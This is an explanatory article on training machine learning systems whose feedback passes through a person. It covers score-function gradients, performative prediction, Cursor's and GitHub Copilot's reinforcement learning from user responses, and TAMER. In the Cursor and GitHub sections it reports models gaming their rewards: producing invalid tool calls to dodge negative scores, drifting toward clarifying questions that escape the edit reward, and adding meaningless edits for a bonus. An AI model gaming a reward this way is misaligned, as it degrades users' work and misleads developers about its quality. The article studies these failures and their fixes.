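# Training machine learning systems that have a person in the middle

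## Why training stops at the person, and the ways around it

In some machine learning systems, one learned part produces something that a person sees, reads or feels, and another learned part or a scoring rule uses the person's response. For example, software draws a chart, an analyst reads it and gives an answer, and a second program turns the answer into a decision. In another case, a language model proposes a line of code, a programmer keeps or deletes it, and the model's developers count the result as a success or a failure.

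Developers train nearly all modern models the same way. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them, and a loss function measures how bad its output was. The gradient is the list of derivatives of that loss, one per parameter. Training repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the gradient, starts at the loss and works backwards through the calculation, multiplying derivatives as it goes. It needs a derivative for every step, but nobody can compute one for a step carried out by a person, such as an analyst. The parts of the system that come before the person therefore get no ordinary gradient, although the parts that come after train normally.

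### One missing factor

All these systems follow the same pipeline. An upstream component f, with parameters θ, takes an input x and produces a message z. A person receives z and gives a response a. A downstream component g, with parameters φ, takes that response and produces a result ŷ, and the loss L compares ŷ with the right answer.

x → f(θ) → z → person → a → g(φ) → ŷ → L

If every arrow were ordinary code, the chain rule of calculus would give the gradient for f as a product of four factors:

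dL/dθ = (∂L/∂ŷ) · (∂ŷ/∂a) · (∂a/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

Backpropagation computes the first two factors from the loss and g, and the last from f. The only missing factor is ∂a/∂z, which measures how the person's response would change if the message changed slightly. When the response is a button press, this derivative isn't useful even in principle, because the press stays the same under small changes to the message until it flips. The probability of a press changes smoothly, but it can't be determined from a single press.

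Speech researchers ran into this gap. *HumanGAN* (2019) describes a generator, a network that turns random noise into data, which learns from people's judgements of how acceptable its output is. In the usual design, a second network judges the output, and gradients flow through it. A follow-up, *HumanACGAN* (2021), explains that when a person replaces that network, the derivative of the sample with respect to θ can be computed, but the derivative of the loss with respect to the sample can't. That pipeline has no g, since the person's rating is itself the score.

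Training g is much easier because its gradient, (∂L/∂ŷ) · (∂ŷ/∂φ), has no term for the person. Developers can record people's responses along with the right answers, then train g on the recordings by ordinary backpropagation as many times as they like, without asking anyone to respond again.

This works until f changes. If the recordings come from people who saw bar charts, and training then moves f towards line charts, the recordings contain nothing about how people answer after a line chart. People may also start answering differently after the same bar chart because they have got used to the system or bored with it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal treatment of this kind of feedback. It replaces the fixed data distribution D of ordinary theory with D(θ), which depends on the deployed model. In its running example, a bank predicts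 a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The obvious remedy is to collect new data and retrain. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single bottom) and if D(θ) changes only a little when θ does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not settle. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the proof doesn't cover most systems with a person in the middle, though retraining them is still reasonable.

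### The score-function estimator

There is a way to get a gradient for f that skips the missing factor altogether. Let f choose its message at random, with probability p(z; θ), and let r(z) be the average reward after message z, where reward is just the loss with its sign turned round. Everything that happens after the message, person and g included, sits inside r. The quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) · r(z), summed over all messages z.

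Differentiating gives Σ r(z) · dp(z; θ)/dθ. Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, each dp/dθ equals p · d log p/dθ, and so

dJ/dθ = Σ p(z; θ) · r(z) · d log p(z; θ)/dθ = E[ r · d log p(z; θ)/dθ ]

The right-hand side is an average over messages sampled from f, so developers can estimate it by showing a person a sampled message, observing the reward, multiplying it by the derivative of the message's log-probability, and averaging over many trials. This is called the score-function estimator. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of such rules under the name REINFORCE and proved that on average they follow the true gradient. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, the same method is called policy gradient.

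f must sample its message. A component that always produces the same message for the same input has no log-probability to differentiate, and its training data never shows what would have happened with another message. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows which steps in a calculation need derivatives and which don't. Anything that θ affects only through a sampled variable can be discontinuous or discrete, and its probabilities can be unknown. This includes a person, whom θ affects only through the sampled message. Backpropagation is still used inside f to compute d log p/dθ through the network's layers.

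A small example makes the price visible. A system shows display A with probability θ = 0.5 and display B otherwise. People answer correctly 80% of the time with A and 60% of the time with B. Average accuracy is 0.6 + 0.2θ, so the true gradient is 0.2. The derivative of the log-probability is 1/θ = 2 when A comes up and −1/(1 − θ) = −2 when B does. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single trial has four possible results:

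| Trial | Probability | Estimate from this trial | Same, after subtracting 0.7 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.40 | +2 | +0.6 |
| A, wrong | 0.10 | 0 | −1.4 |
| B, correct | 0.30 | −2 | −0.6 |
| B, wrong | 0.20 | 0 | +1.4 |

The third column averages 0.2, the true gradient, but no individual trial is close to 0.2, and the variance is 2.76. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, a quarter of the gradient's size, takes 2.76/0.05², or about 1,100 responses. That is enough for one reasonably precise step for one parameter. The step changes θ, so the next estimate needs new on-policy data, meaning responses collected with the updated version of f.

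The last column shows the simplest improvement, which is to subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward. This doesn't change the average, because the derivatives of the log-probability average to zero. With a baseline of 0.7, the overall accuracy, the variance drops to 0.80 and the number of responses needed drops to 320. The table also shows why a baseline helps. Without one, every correct answer makes the display on screen more likely, including correct answers after B, and wrong answers have no effect. The better display is favored only because more correct answers follow it. Williams points out that a version of this two-choice rule eventually settles permanently on one choice, with some probability that it's the worse one.

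In the example, the average reward is the best baseline at θ = 0.5 but not at θ = 0.9, where the variance-minimising baseline is 0.62 and the average reward is 0.78. Even there, using the average raises the variance by only about 11%, from 2.58 to 2.86. Keane and Gao (2022) found the same pattern more generally in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*. They derived the optimal baseline and showed that it can be arbitrarily better in constructed cases, but that an estimate of the expected reward usually does about as well.

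With two displays, none of this beats a plain A/B test. Showing each display to 160 people and subtracting the two accuracies also takes 320 responses for a standard error of 0.05. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, a survey by Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), treats estimators built from such differences as a separate family, called measure-valued, alongside score-function and pathwise estimators. Pathwise estimators differentiate through the sampled value itself, so they need the missing factor and don't help here. The score-function estimator is useful when there are far too many possible messages to test in pairs, as with paragraphs of text. But its variance also grows with the size of the message, often in proportion to the number of sampled variables, as Schulman and colleagues note.

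Old responses can still be useful. If f has moved from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.9, a developer can weight each old trial with A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each old trial with B by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The reweighted average is 0.78, which is the right accuracy for θ = 0.9 as long as people still respond to each display as they did before.

### When people change with the system

A person's response to a given message often depends on how the system has been behaving, and therefore on its parameters θ. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives two examples: students may reorganise how they study around an AI tutor, and pilots who rely heavily on the autopilot can lose some of their flying skill.

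Suppose people in the two-display example get better at A the more they see it, so that their accuracy on A is 0.6 + 0.4θ. At θ = 0.5 that is still 80%, so anyone collecting data at that setting sees the same numbers as before. But overall accuracy is now 0.6 + 0.4θ², and its derivative at 0.5 is 0.4. The score-function estimator still converges to 0.2, so more data doesn't correct the error. Reweighting the old trials for θ = 0.9 also gives the wrong accuracy, 0.78, whereas people who had adapted to that setting would reach 0.92.

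What went missing shows up as soon as the reward depends on θ directly. Writing it as r(z; θ) and applying the product rule gives

dJ/dθ = E[ r(z; θ) · d log p(z; θ)/dθ ] + E[ ∂r(z; θ)/∂θ ]

The second part of the true gradient is the adaptation term, which comes from people changing how they respond as the system changes. In the example it equals 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, half of the total. Williams's proof excludes this term because one step relies on the parameters having no further influence on the reward once the output is known. Williams also explicitly assumes that the distribution of rewards stays the same over time, which is false while people are still adjusting.

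The damage here is mild because both parts have the same sign, and training is only slower than it could be. It is worse if people adapt the other way, growing careless with A as it becomes routine, so that their accuracy with it is 1 − 0.4θ. At θ = 0.5 that accuracy is again 80%, and the estimator again returns 0.2. But overall accuracy is now 0.6 + 0.4θ − 0.4θ², which peaks at θ = 0.5. The estimator pushes θ from this best value all the way to 1, where overall accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, no better than showing B to everyone.

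Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) give an example with the same algebra in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. They split the gradient into a part that ordinary retraining follows and a part that accounts for the shift in the data. In their example, gradient-based retraining, if it converges, ends at twice the optimal value. Perdomo and colleagues call such a stopping point performatively stable, meaning that no other model does better on the data this model brings about. This is a weaker property than being the best model when the data's reaction to each model is taken into account.

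Putting the adaptation term back in may not always be the right choice, because the full gradient favours any change in people that lowers the loss. That includes becoming more predictable as well as learning to read a display well. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A model predicts that an event will happen with probability 0.5 + θ for one group of cases and 0.5 − θ for another. The true probabilities are 0.5 ± (μ + εθ), so ε measures how strongly predictions affect outcomes. With μ and ε both at 0.2, a model that ignores the effect uses θ = 0.20, retraining settles at 0.25, and the lowest loss is at 0.33. At that optimum, the model predicts 83% for events that happen 77% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the loss because it pushes outcomes towards certainty, which makes them easier to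 predict.

Estimating the adaptation term also takes a lot of data. In the example where people improve with A, a developer could run the system at θ = 0.4 and at θ = 0.6, wait for people to settle at each, and compare accuracies of 66.4% and 74.4%. The slope between them is 0.4, which is the correct value. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 8,300 responses, against 320 for the estimator that leaves the term out. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) refine this idea in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*. Their method deploys the model with each parameter shifted slightly up and slightly down, and measures how the data change. A model with n parameters then needs 2n extra deployments for every update, and in the case they analyse the number of samples grows as n to the power 2.5. Ten times the parameters means roughly 300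 times the data, which makes the method impractical for a neural network of any size. Izzo and colleagues avoid the extra deployments by reusing the history of earlier ones, but their guarantees rest on much narrower assumptions.

Waiting for people to adapt also slows training. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) cite a figure of about 330 minutes for people to finish adapting to an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body. With ten adjustable settings, one update would require testing 20 shifted versions, two per setting, and would take some 110 hours of use if the person adapted fully to each.

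Reinforcement learning has its own version of the full gradient. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, proved a theorem that adds two terms to the usual policy gradient, one for how the environment's rewards change with the policy and one for how its transitions change. Their algorithm reached an average return of about 18 in a simulated grid world, where one of the retraining methods stayed near 0. Computing the extra terms requires the derivative of the environment's behaviour with respect to the policy, so using the algorithm with real people would again need a model of the person. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such a model by perturbing the policy and estimating the full gradient from the differences in return. They prove that this reaches the optimum in polynomial time if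 the environment's reaction is weak enough relative to a smoothing term they add. Neither result comes from an experiment on people, and Basu and colleagues remark that the grid world is the only benchmark the field has.

### Other ways around the gap

The missing factor can also come from a human surrogate, a learned model that predicts the person's response from the message. Developers put the surrogate in the person's place during training and backpropagate through it. The idea goes back at least to 1987, when work by Munro backpropagated through a learned model of the reward. Williams cites this work and contrasts it with his own model-free approach. A surrogate can answer thousands of queries, which would tire a person, but it replaces noise with bias. Training f requires the surrogate's slope to be right, and the slope can be wrong even when the surrogate predicts responses well on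 average. Training also moves f towards messages that the surrogate rates highly, including those it overrates. A surrogate that plays a user in conversation is called a user simulator, and is now usually a language model.

Park and Collins offer a careful design for cases where every data point takes a person's time. Their method learns two models at once: a forward model that predicts bodily outcomes from a robot's control settings, and a model of which outcomes the particular user prefers. It picks each new trial to reduce the uncertainty in both, and gives recent trials more weight when users are still adapting. It then uses the two models to choose the final setting without further trials. So far they have tested it on 30 simulated users, each with randomly drawn responses and preferences.

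A cruder option is to train each component on its own objective instead of on the result of the whole pipeline. Developers might train f to produce accurate forecasts and g to interpret typical answers, and hope that the person between them uses the forecasts well. This approach is common because it needs no people during training. Its weakness is that improving one component can make the final output worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), a study of systems assembled from individually trained components, lists this problem among their characteristic ones and calls it "non-monotonic error propagation".

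In interactive reinforcement learning, a person gives feedback or corrections while the agent acts. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) lists the usual forms as preferences, demonstrations and corrective actions. Because the person supplies the training signal directly, training does not have to wait for the pipeline's final result, although the feedback still arrives slightly after the action that prompted it. The person's judgement therefore limits the quality of the signal. *Assessing Policy Updates* adds that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell if their feedback improved the agent.

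Gradient-free search treats the person as a black box and tries variations. The speech generators mentioned earlier use a form of it called natural evolution strategies. The system takes a generated sound, adds a small random change to make one version and subtracts the same change to make another, and asks a listener how much better one is than the other. It averages many of these changes, each weighted by the listener's answer, to estimate the missing derivative, and backpropagation handles the rest of the chain. (Adding random noise to an output is a form of sampling, so this is closely related to the score-function estimator.) The method depends on listeners hearing a difference. According to *HumanDiffusion* (2023), people can't tell apart two samples that are both far from acceptable, so the estimate is poor where the generator is worst. *HumanDiffusion* also warns that training has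 to stop early, before the generator collapses to a narrow range of sounds.

### Which component, and which action

Even a perfect gradient shows only how to change θ for the current person and the current g. When something fails, developers usually want to know more. Credit assignment means working out what caused a good or bad outcome, and a pipeline with a person in it raises two credit assignment problems.

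One approach is to find which component is at fault, whether f, the person or g. This is hard even when no person is involved. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an image-captioning system that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector had found a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The language model had built a plausible sentence around it, and the ranking step had picked that sentence out of 500 despite the low confidence. Each component was slightly wrong, and none made up for the others.

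In the example of the two displays, suppose g interprets every answer given after B correctly, but garbles 30% of the correct answers given after A. The success rate with A is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, against 60% with B. The gradient for f is −0.04, so training shifts f towards B, the display that people read less well. The shift is right if g has to stay as it is, but a mistake if someone could repair it, and the reward is the same in both cases. For captioning, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* proposes having people correct one component's output, running the rest of the system on the corrected version, and measuring how much the final result improves. This test is harder with a person inside the pipeline, because somebody who has already answered a question can't come to it fresh a second time. A different person has to do the rerun, and differences between people then blur the comparison.

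The other problem is finding which earlier action mattered when f acts several times before any result arrives. Suppose f chooses between styles A and B, as before, for each of ten messages in a conversation, and only one message affects whether the user ends up with the right answer. The simplest form of the estimator multiplies the final reward by the sum of all ten log-probability derivatives, which Williams describes as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Nine of the ten terms are noise, and even with the baseline the variance rises from 0.80 to 8.36, so it takes about 3,300 whole conversations instead of 320 responses. Schulman and colleagues give the standard partial fix, which is to multiply each action's term only by the rewards that the action could have influenced, but this doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end.

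Recent work on teams of language-model agents addresses both questions together. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the cause of a failure as a pair, an agent and a time step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which an error is decisive if correcting that one step would have rescued the task, and stresses that a failure may become visible well after the step that caused it. If correcting any one of several steps would have rescued the task, the earliest counts as the cause by convention. This convention has an odd effect when there is a person in the middle. If a chart was confusing and the analyst also read it carelessly, correcting either would have saved the result, but the convention always attributes the failure to the chart, because f comes first.

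## Code suggestions trained on what programmers accept: Cursor

Credit assignment is simplest when a person responds to each message separately and immediately. Code completion comes close. Cursor, a code editor with language models built in, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on without it. The Tab model is the upstream component, and there is no downstream component, because a fixed rule turns the programmer's response into a reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on these responses with a score-function estimator.

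### A reward that sets a threshold

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing as well as what to show. Cursor's example reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward shows those suggestions and holds back the rest. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Adding 0.25 to all three original rewards does not change which policy is best, since a constant works like a baseline. The rule is then easier to read, with a reward of 1 for an acceptance, 0 for a rejection and 0.25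 for showing nothing.

Whether 25% is a good threshold depends on how the programmer's time is spent. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with millions of users, and derived the break-even probability:

p* = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting − time to fix it after accepting)

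If a suggestion takes 3 seconds to check, 20 to write by hand and 8 to fix, with no waiting, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. For a long function that takes 10 seconds to check, 100 to write and 20 to fix, the threshold is 12.5%. For a variable name that takes 1 second to check and 2 to type, with nothing to fix, it is 50%. A single threshold of 25% therefore lets through too many short suggestions and too few long ones. Mozannar and colleagues couldn't apply the formula directly, because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time.

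Rewarding acceptance favours short suggestions for another reason. Suppose each line of a ten-line suggestion is independently right with probability 0.9, and programmers accept only text that is entirely right. The whole block has a 35% chance of acceptance and an average reward of 0.10. Shown one line at a time, the same code has an average reward of 0.65 per line, or 6.5 in total.

Mozannar and colleagues looked for this bias in a model they had trained to predict acceptance. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible length, and checked which length the model rated highest. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-rated piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token, such as "return". The model was trained only on Copilot's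 suggestions, which may have been short, so part of the bias could come from the data. Cursor's production reward is more complicated than the example and accounts for the suggestion's size, but the company hasn't published the formula.

### Changing the model or filtering its output

The simpler alternative is to leave the model unchanged and hide its weaker suggestions. In 2022 a programmer who reverse-engineered Copilot's editor extension found a small classifier that did this. According to Jackson and colleagues, it used 11 features, including the programming language, the characters before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the classifier's score was below 15%, the extension showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but GitHub's training target is unknown.

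Mozannar and colleagues built a stronger filter from the responses of 535 programmers at Microsoft to about 169,000 Copilot suggestions, and GitHub later adopted a minimal version of it. The filter has a separate objective: to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. Training uses ordinary supervised learning and can go through the same recordings many times.

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher accept rate. Assuming the same number of requests, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the gain comes from having fewer suggestions to reject. A filter on the old model could in principle do almost as well. If it hid 21% of the old suggestions, and programmers would have rejected all of those, the accept rate would rise by 27%.

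| | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Tab model against the previous one | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Filter by Mozannar and colleagues, applied to old logs | −25% | +26% | −6% |

The second row follows from their finding that the filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected. Hiding them would raise the accept rate from 22.5% to 28.3%. (Their estimate of the gain is 7.2 percentage points instead of 5.8, because their formula treats the lost acceptances as a share of accepted suggestions, when they are a share of all suggestions.) The comparison is rough, because the two rows come from different products and programmers, and nobody used the filter live in that evaluation. Still, it suggests that a good filter could achieve most of Cursor's result.

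A filter can't replace a bad suggestion with a better one. Cursor changed the model itself for this reason, and to reuse what the model had already learned about code. But the company's figures compare two versions of its product, and it has not published a test comparing this training method with a filter on the same model.

Neither approach has data on what the programmer is doing between keystrokes. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review recordings of their own sessions and label their state at each suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of the acceptance predictor from 62% to 84%. Missing this information limits how well a filter can predict acceptance. It also adds noise to the score-function estimator's reward. That noise averages out over enough responses, but the trained model still can't time its suggestions to suit the programmer's state.

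### Why the responses have to be fresh

The estimator needs on-policy data, so Cursor releases each new version to users immediately and collects their responses. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle, a volume few other organisations could match.

The alternative is importance weighting, the standard name for reweighting old trials as in the two-display example. Suppose that at one point in a file the old model suggests a whole loop 10% of the time and a single line 90% of the time. Programmers accept the loop half the time and the line 30% of the time, so under Cursor's example reward, the average reward is 0.25 for the loop and 0.05 for the line. The new model suggests the loop 60% of the time and the line 40%, so its true average reward is 0.17. The old recordings average only 0.07. Giving each recorded loop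 a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and each recorded line a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 raises their average to the new model's 0.17.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. A tenth of the recordings now carry 60% of the weight, and the variance per response rises from 0.24 with fresh data to 1.13. The developer therefore needs 4.7 times as many old responses as fresh ones for the same precision. If the update had only raised the loop's probability from 10% to 12%, the developer would need less than 2% more. But a language model builds its suggestion token by token, and the weights for each token multiply. An update that makes each of 20 tokens 10% more likely gives the whole suggestion a weight of 1.1²⁰, about 6.7.

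Weighting can't make up for missing data on suggestions the old model never made, because no programmer responded to them. Fresh data can also have this problem if the model has almost stopped making a certain kind of suggestion, since there will be hardly any evidence that programmers would now accept it.

Frequent data collection keeps up with programmers' habits. If programmers look at suggestions more carefully once fewer appear, the next cycle's data will include the change. But the adaptation term is still missing, because each update is calculated as if programmers will keep treating a given suggestion as they do today.

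### From single suggestions to whole tasks

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it edits files and runs commands for the programmer. Its main reinforcement learning uses realistic Cursor sessions rather than live responses. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes these sessions as having the same tools as the product and running on a platform that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments.

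*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to train on live use as well. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs its test suites to catch regressions, and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

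Jackson and colleagues argue for using real people because the computer is much easier to simulate than its user. Training on live responses avoids the errors that a user simulator would introduce. However, the reward is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress even with on-policy data. They add that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if users have been rejecting some habit, their old rejections would continue to count against it after the model had dropped it.

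In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Changes of 2% or 3% are hard to detect in this kind of test. In the main final experiment of *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Copilot developers, accepted suggestions per user rose by 4.43%, plus or minus 7.41%. Cursor may have had enough users to measure its effects reliably, but it reports neither the number of users nor margins of error, so outsiders can't tell. As with Tab, the test compares versions of the product, so it doesn't show how much the same effort would have achieved with simulated users.

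### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two failures in Composer's training, both errors of credit assignment. One involved tool calls, the commands the model issues to read files or use the terminal. Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call, which taught the model to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

If a task has a 20% chance of success, and the rewards are +1 for success and −1 for failure, the average reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Discarding a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, because it adds nothing to the update, so a broken call scores better than trying. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −1, they score worse than trying, which removes the incentive to make them.

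A baseline can make this error larger. The estimator multiplies by the reward minus the baseline, so a discarded example counts as if its reward equaled the baseline. If the model succeeds on 70% of all tasks, its average reward is 0.4. With that as the baseline, a broken call counts for more than the average real attempt on any task with a success rate below 70%. Without a baseline, the threshold is 50%. A separate baseline for each task, computed from the kept attempts, would remove the incentive to make broken calls, because the average attempt would then count as zero too.

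The other, subtler failure involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and a clarifying question contains no edit, so asking one couldn't lower that part of the score. Suppose a risky edit succeeds 40% of the time and so is worth −0.2. Asking first may well be the right choice. If the answer raises the chance of success to 70%, and interrupting the user counts as −0.1, then asking is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the request was already clear and the answer changes nothing, asking is worth −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. A reward based only on edits gives both questions a 0, because it includes neither the later result nor the user's lost time.

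According to Jackson and colleagues, this incentive never reversed, and editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. That makes sense for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas a programmer who asks Composer for a change and gets a question back is still waiting for the change.

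Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice when they don't get what they need, whereas in simulated training a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This is partly right, but users' dissatisfaction corrects the model only if it affects the reward or the developers learn of it. In both failures, the reward left out the outcome that would have bothered users.

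In longer tasks, it is harder to identify which action affected the outcome. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) gives the example of a single call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls, which hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and computes how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, on that turn only. Because the hint comes from Cursor rather than the user's response, the method works only for mistakes that the developers can already identify and describe.

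### GitHub's automatic grader

GitHub now trains Copilot with the same estimator but without live users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how the model generates eight responses to each recorded editing situation, and an automatic grader passes or fails each one. The grader combines fixed checks, such as whether the code still compiles, with grades from a large language model. The developers revised that model's instructions over 24 rounds to bring its grades closer to what programmers had accepted and dismissed. The grader is therefore a kind of human surrogate, although the training does not backpropagate through it.

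The arrangement keeps the data on-policy without releasing anything, since the grader can score new responses at any time. It also needs far fewer responses: one update starts from 512, eight for each of 64 situations, while a Tab cycle uses millions of requests. This is partly because the eight responses share a baseline, which cancels out differences in difficulty between situations. A programmer at work can't give eight independent reactions to the same situation. GitHub's grader also fails malformed responses instead of discarding them, which closes the loophole in Composer's training.

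The grader's scores can fail to reflect what programmers want. When the developers added a small bonus for responses with several edits, the models began to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The developers also compared their five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 live experiments and found no correlation that was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

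The final model did well on most offline tests. In a live experiment, however, users dismissed 12.24% more suggestions than with the system it was meant to replace. After the developers changed how the editor displayed suggestions, users dismissed 10.06% fewer than with the old system. Neither difference was significant after correction. One of the display changes stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form. In a separate comparison with the model held fixed, that change cut dismissals by 22.40%, so a reward based on dismissals would have penalized the model for a fault in the editor.

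### Acceptance and usefulness

The live experiment with GitHub's new model alone also shows that acceptance can be an unreliable sign that programmers will keep the code. The number of accepted suggestions didn't change significantly, but the amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.27%.

Bugs take longer than 30 seconds to appear. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) cites studies of earlier assistants in which the bugs that came with suggestions were often subtle and hard to undo. It also cites an industry report that found a strong correlation between the use of AI completion and code churn, meaning code that programmers soon rewrite or delete. The correlation doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the churn, but if they did, a reward based on acceptance would miss the damage.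 The reward for an accepted suggestion is +0.75 even if a hurried programmer didn't read it. Some acceptances may also be unintentional, since complaints in a small survey of Copilot users included suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key.

Rejections are misleading too, because a programmer may reject a suggestion with the wrong arguments even though it reminded them of the function they were looking for. De Moor and colleagues partly allowed for this in their own filter. They counted any moment when a programmer explicitly asked for a suggestion as a good time to show one, even if the programmer then rejected it. A filter trained this way scored best of those they tried with 34 developers, on a measure they had designed themselves.

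Basing Composer's reward on better but slower evidence, such as whether an edit survives for weeks, would conflict with the need for on-policy data. At one new version every five hours, a bug found after two weeks would reflect a model roughly 67 versions old. Jackson and colleagues expect a milder form of this trade-off as Composer takes on longer tasks. Most feedback now arrives within an hour, but they think it will become less frequent and more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

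Users who leave provide no further feedback. If half of 100 programmers accept 40% of suggestions and the other half accept 10%, the average is 25%. If half of the second group then gives up on the product, the average among those who remain is 30%. The accept rate has risen by a fifth although the suggestions have not improved, and the data for further training comes mostly from people who were already satisfied. A randomised experiment can detect this if it counts everyone assigned to each version, including those who stop using it. GitHub's experiments include one measure of this kind, the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days.

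## Agents trained by a person's live feedback: TAMER, COACH and their successors

In interactive reinforcement learning, the person watches the agent in order to teach it, unlike a programmer who ignores a suggestion from Cursor while busy with something else. This trainer reacts by pressing a key for approval or disapproval, moving a slider, or taking over the controls. The agent is the upstream component, and its visible behaviour is the message. The simplest designs have no downstream component, because the trainer's reaction is itself the reward. After training, the agent usually works alone.

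Live feedback makes it easier to find out which action mattered, because a trainer who knows a game such as Tetris can judge each move as it happens, including its likely consequences. The difficulty now is that the trainer's reactions come late and change as the agent improves.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback when the agent takes action a in state s. At every time step, the agent goes through the same routine:

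1. It adds up the feedback h that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If h isn't zero, it subtracts the feedback it had predicted for the previous action and adjusts Ĥ to reduce this error.
3. It takes the action for which Ĥ now predicts the highest feedback.

Ĥ is a human surrogate. When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can compare Ĥ's predictions for them directly, without backpropagating through Ĥ. The agent also looks only one step ahead. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up expected future rewards, but Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already taken the future into account when judging an action. Nor does the agent need to try random actions, as long as the trainer knows what good behaviour looks like. Repeated disapproval lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one.

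TAMER's advantage is a fast start. Nine people trained agents with it to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. An earlier method that learned from the game's own score needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that search over whole strategies eventually cleared more than 300,000 lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred. Most of the TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

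### Dividing one key press among several actions

A Tetris agent makes less than one move per second, so the trainer can respond to each. In Knox and Stone's other test, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. It chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, so each action is over before the trainer can press a key in response.

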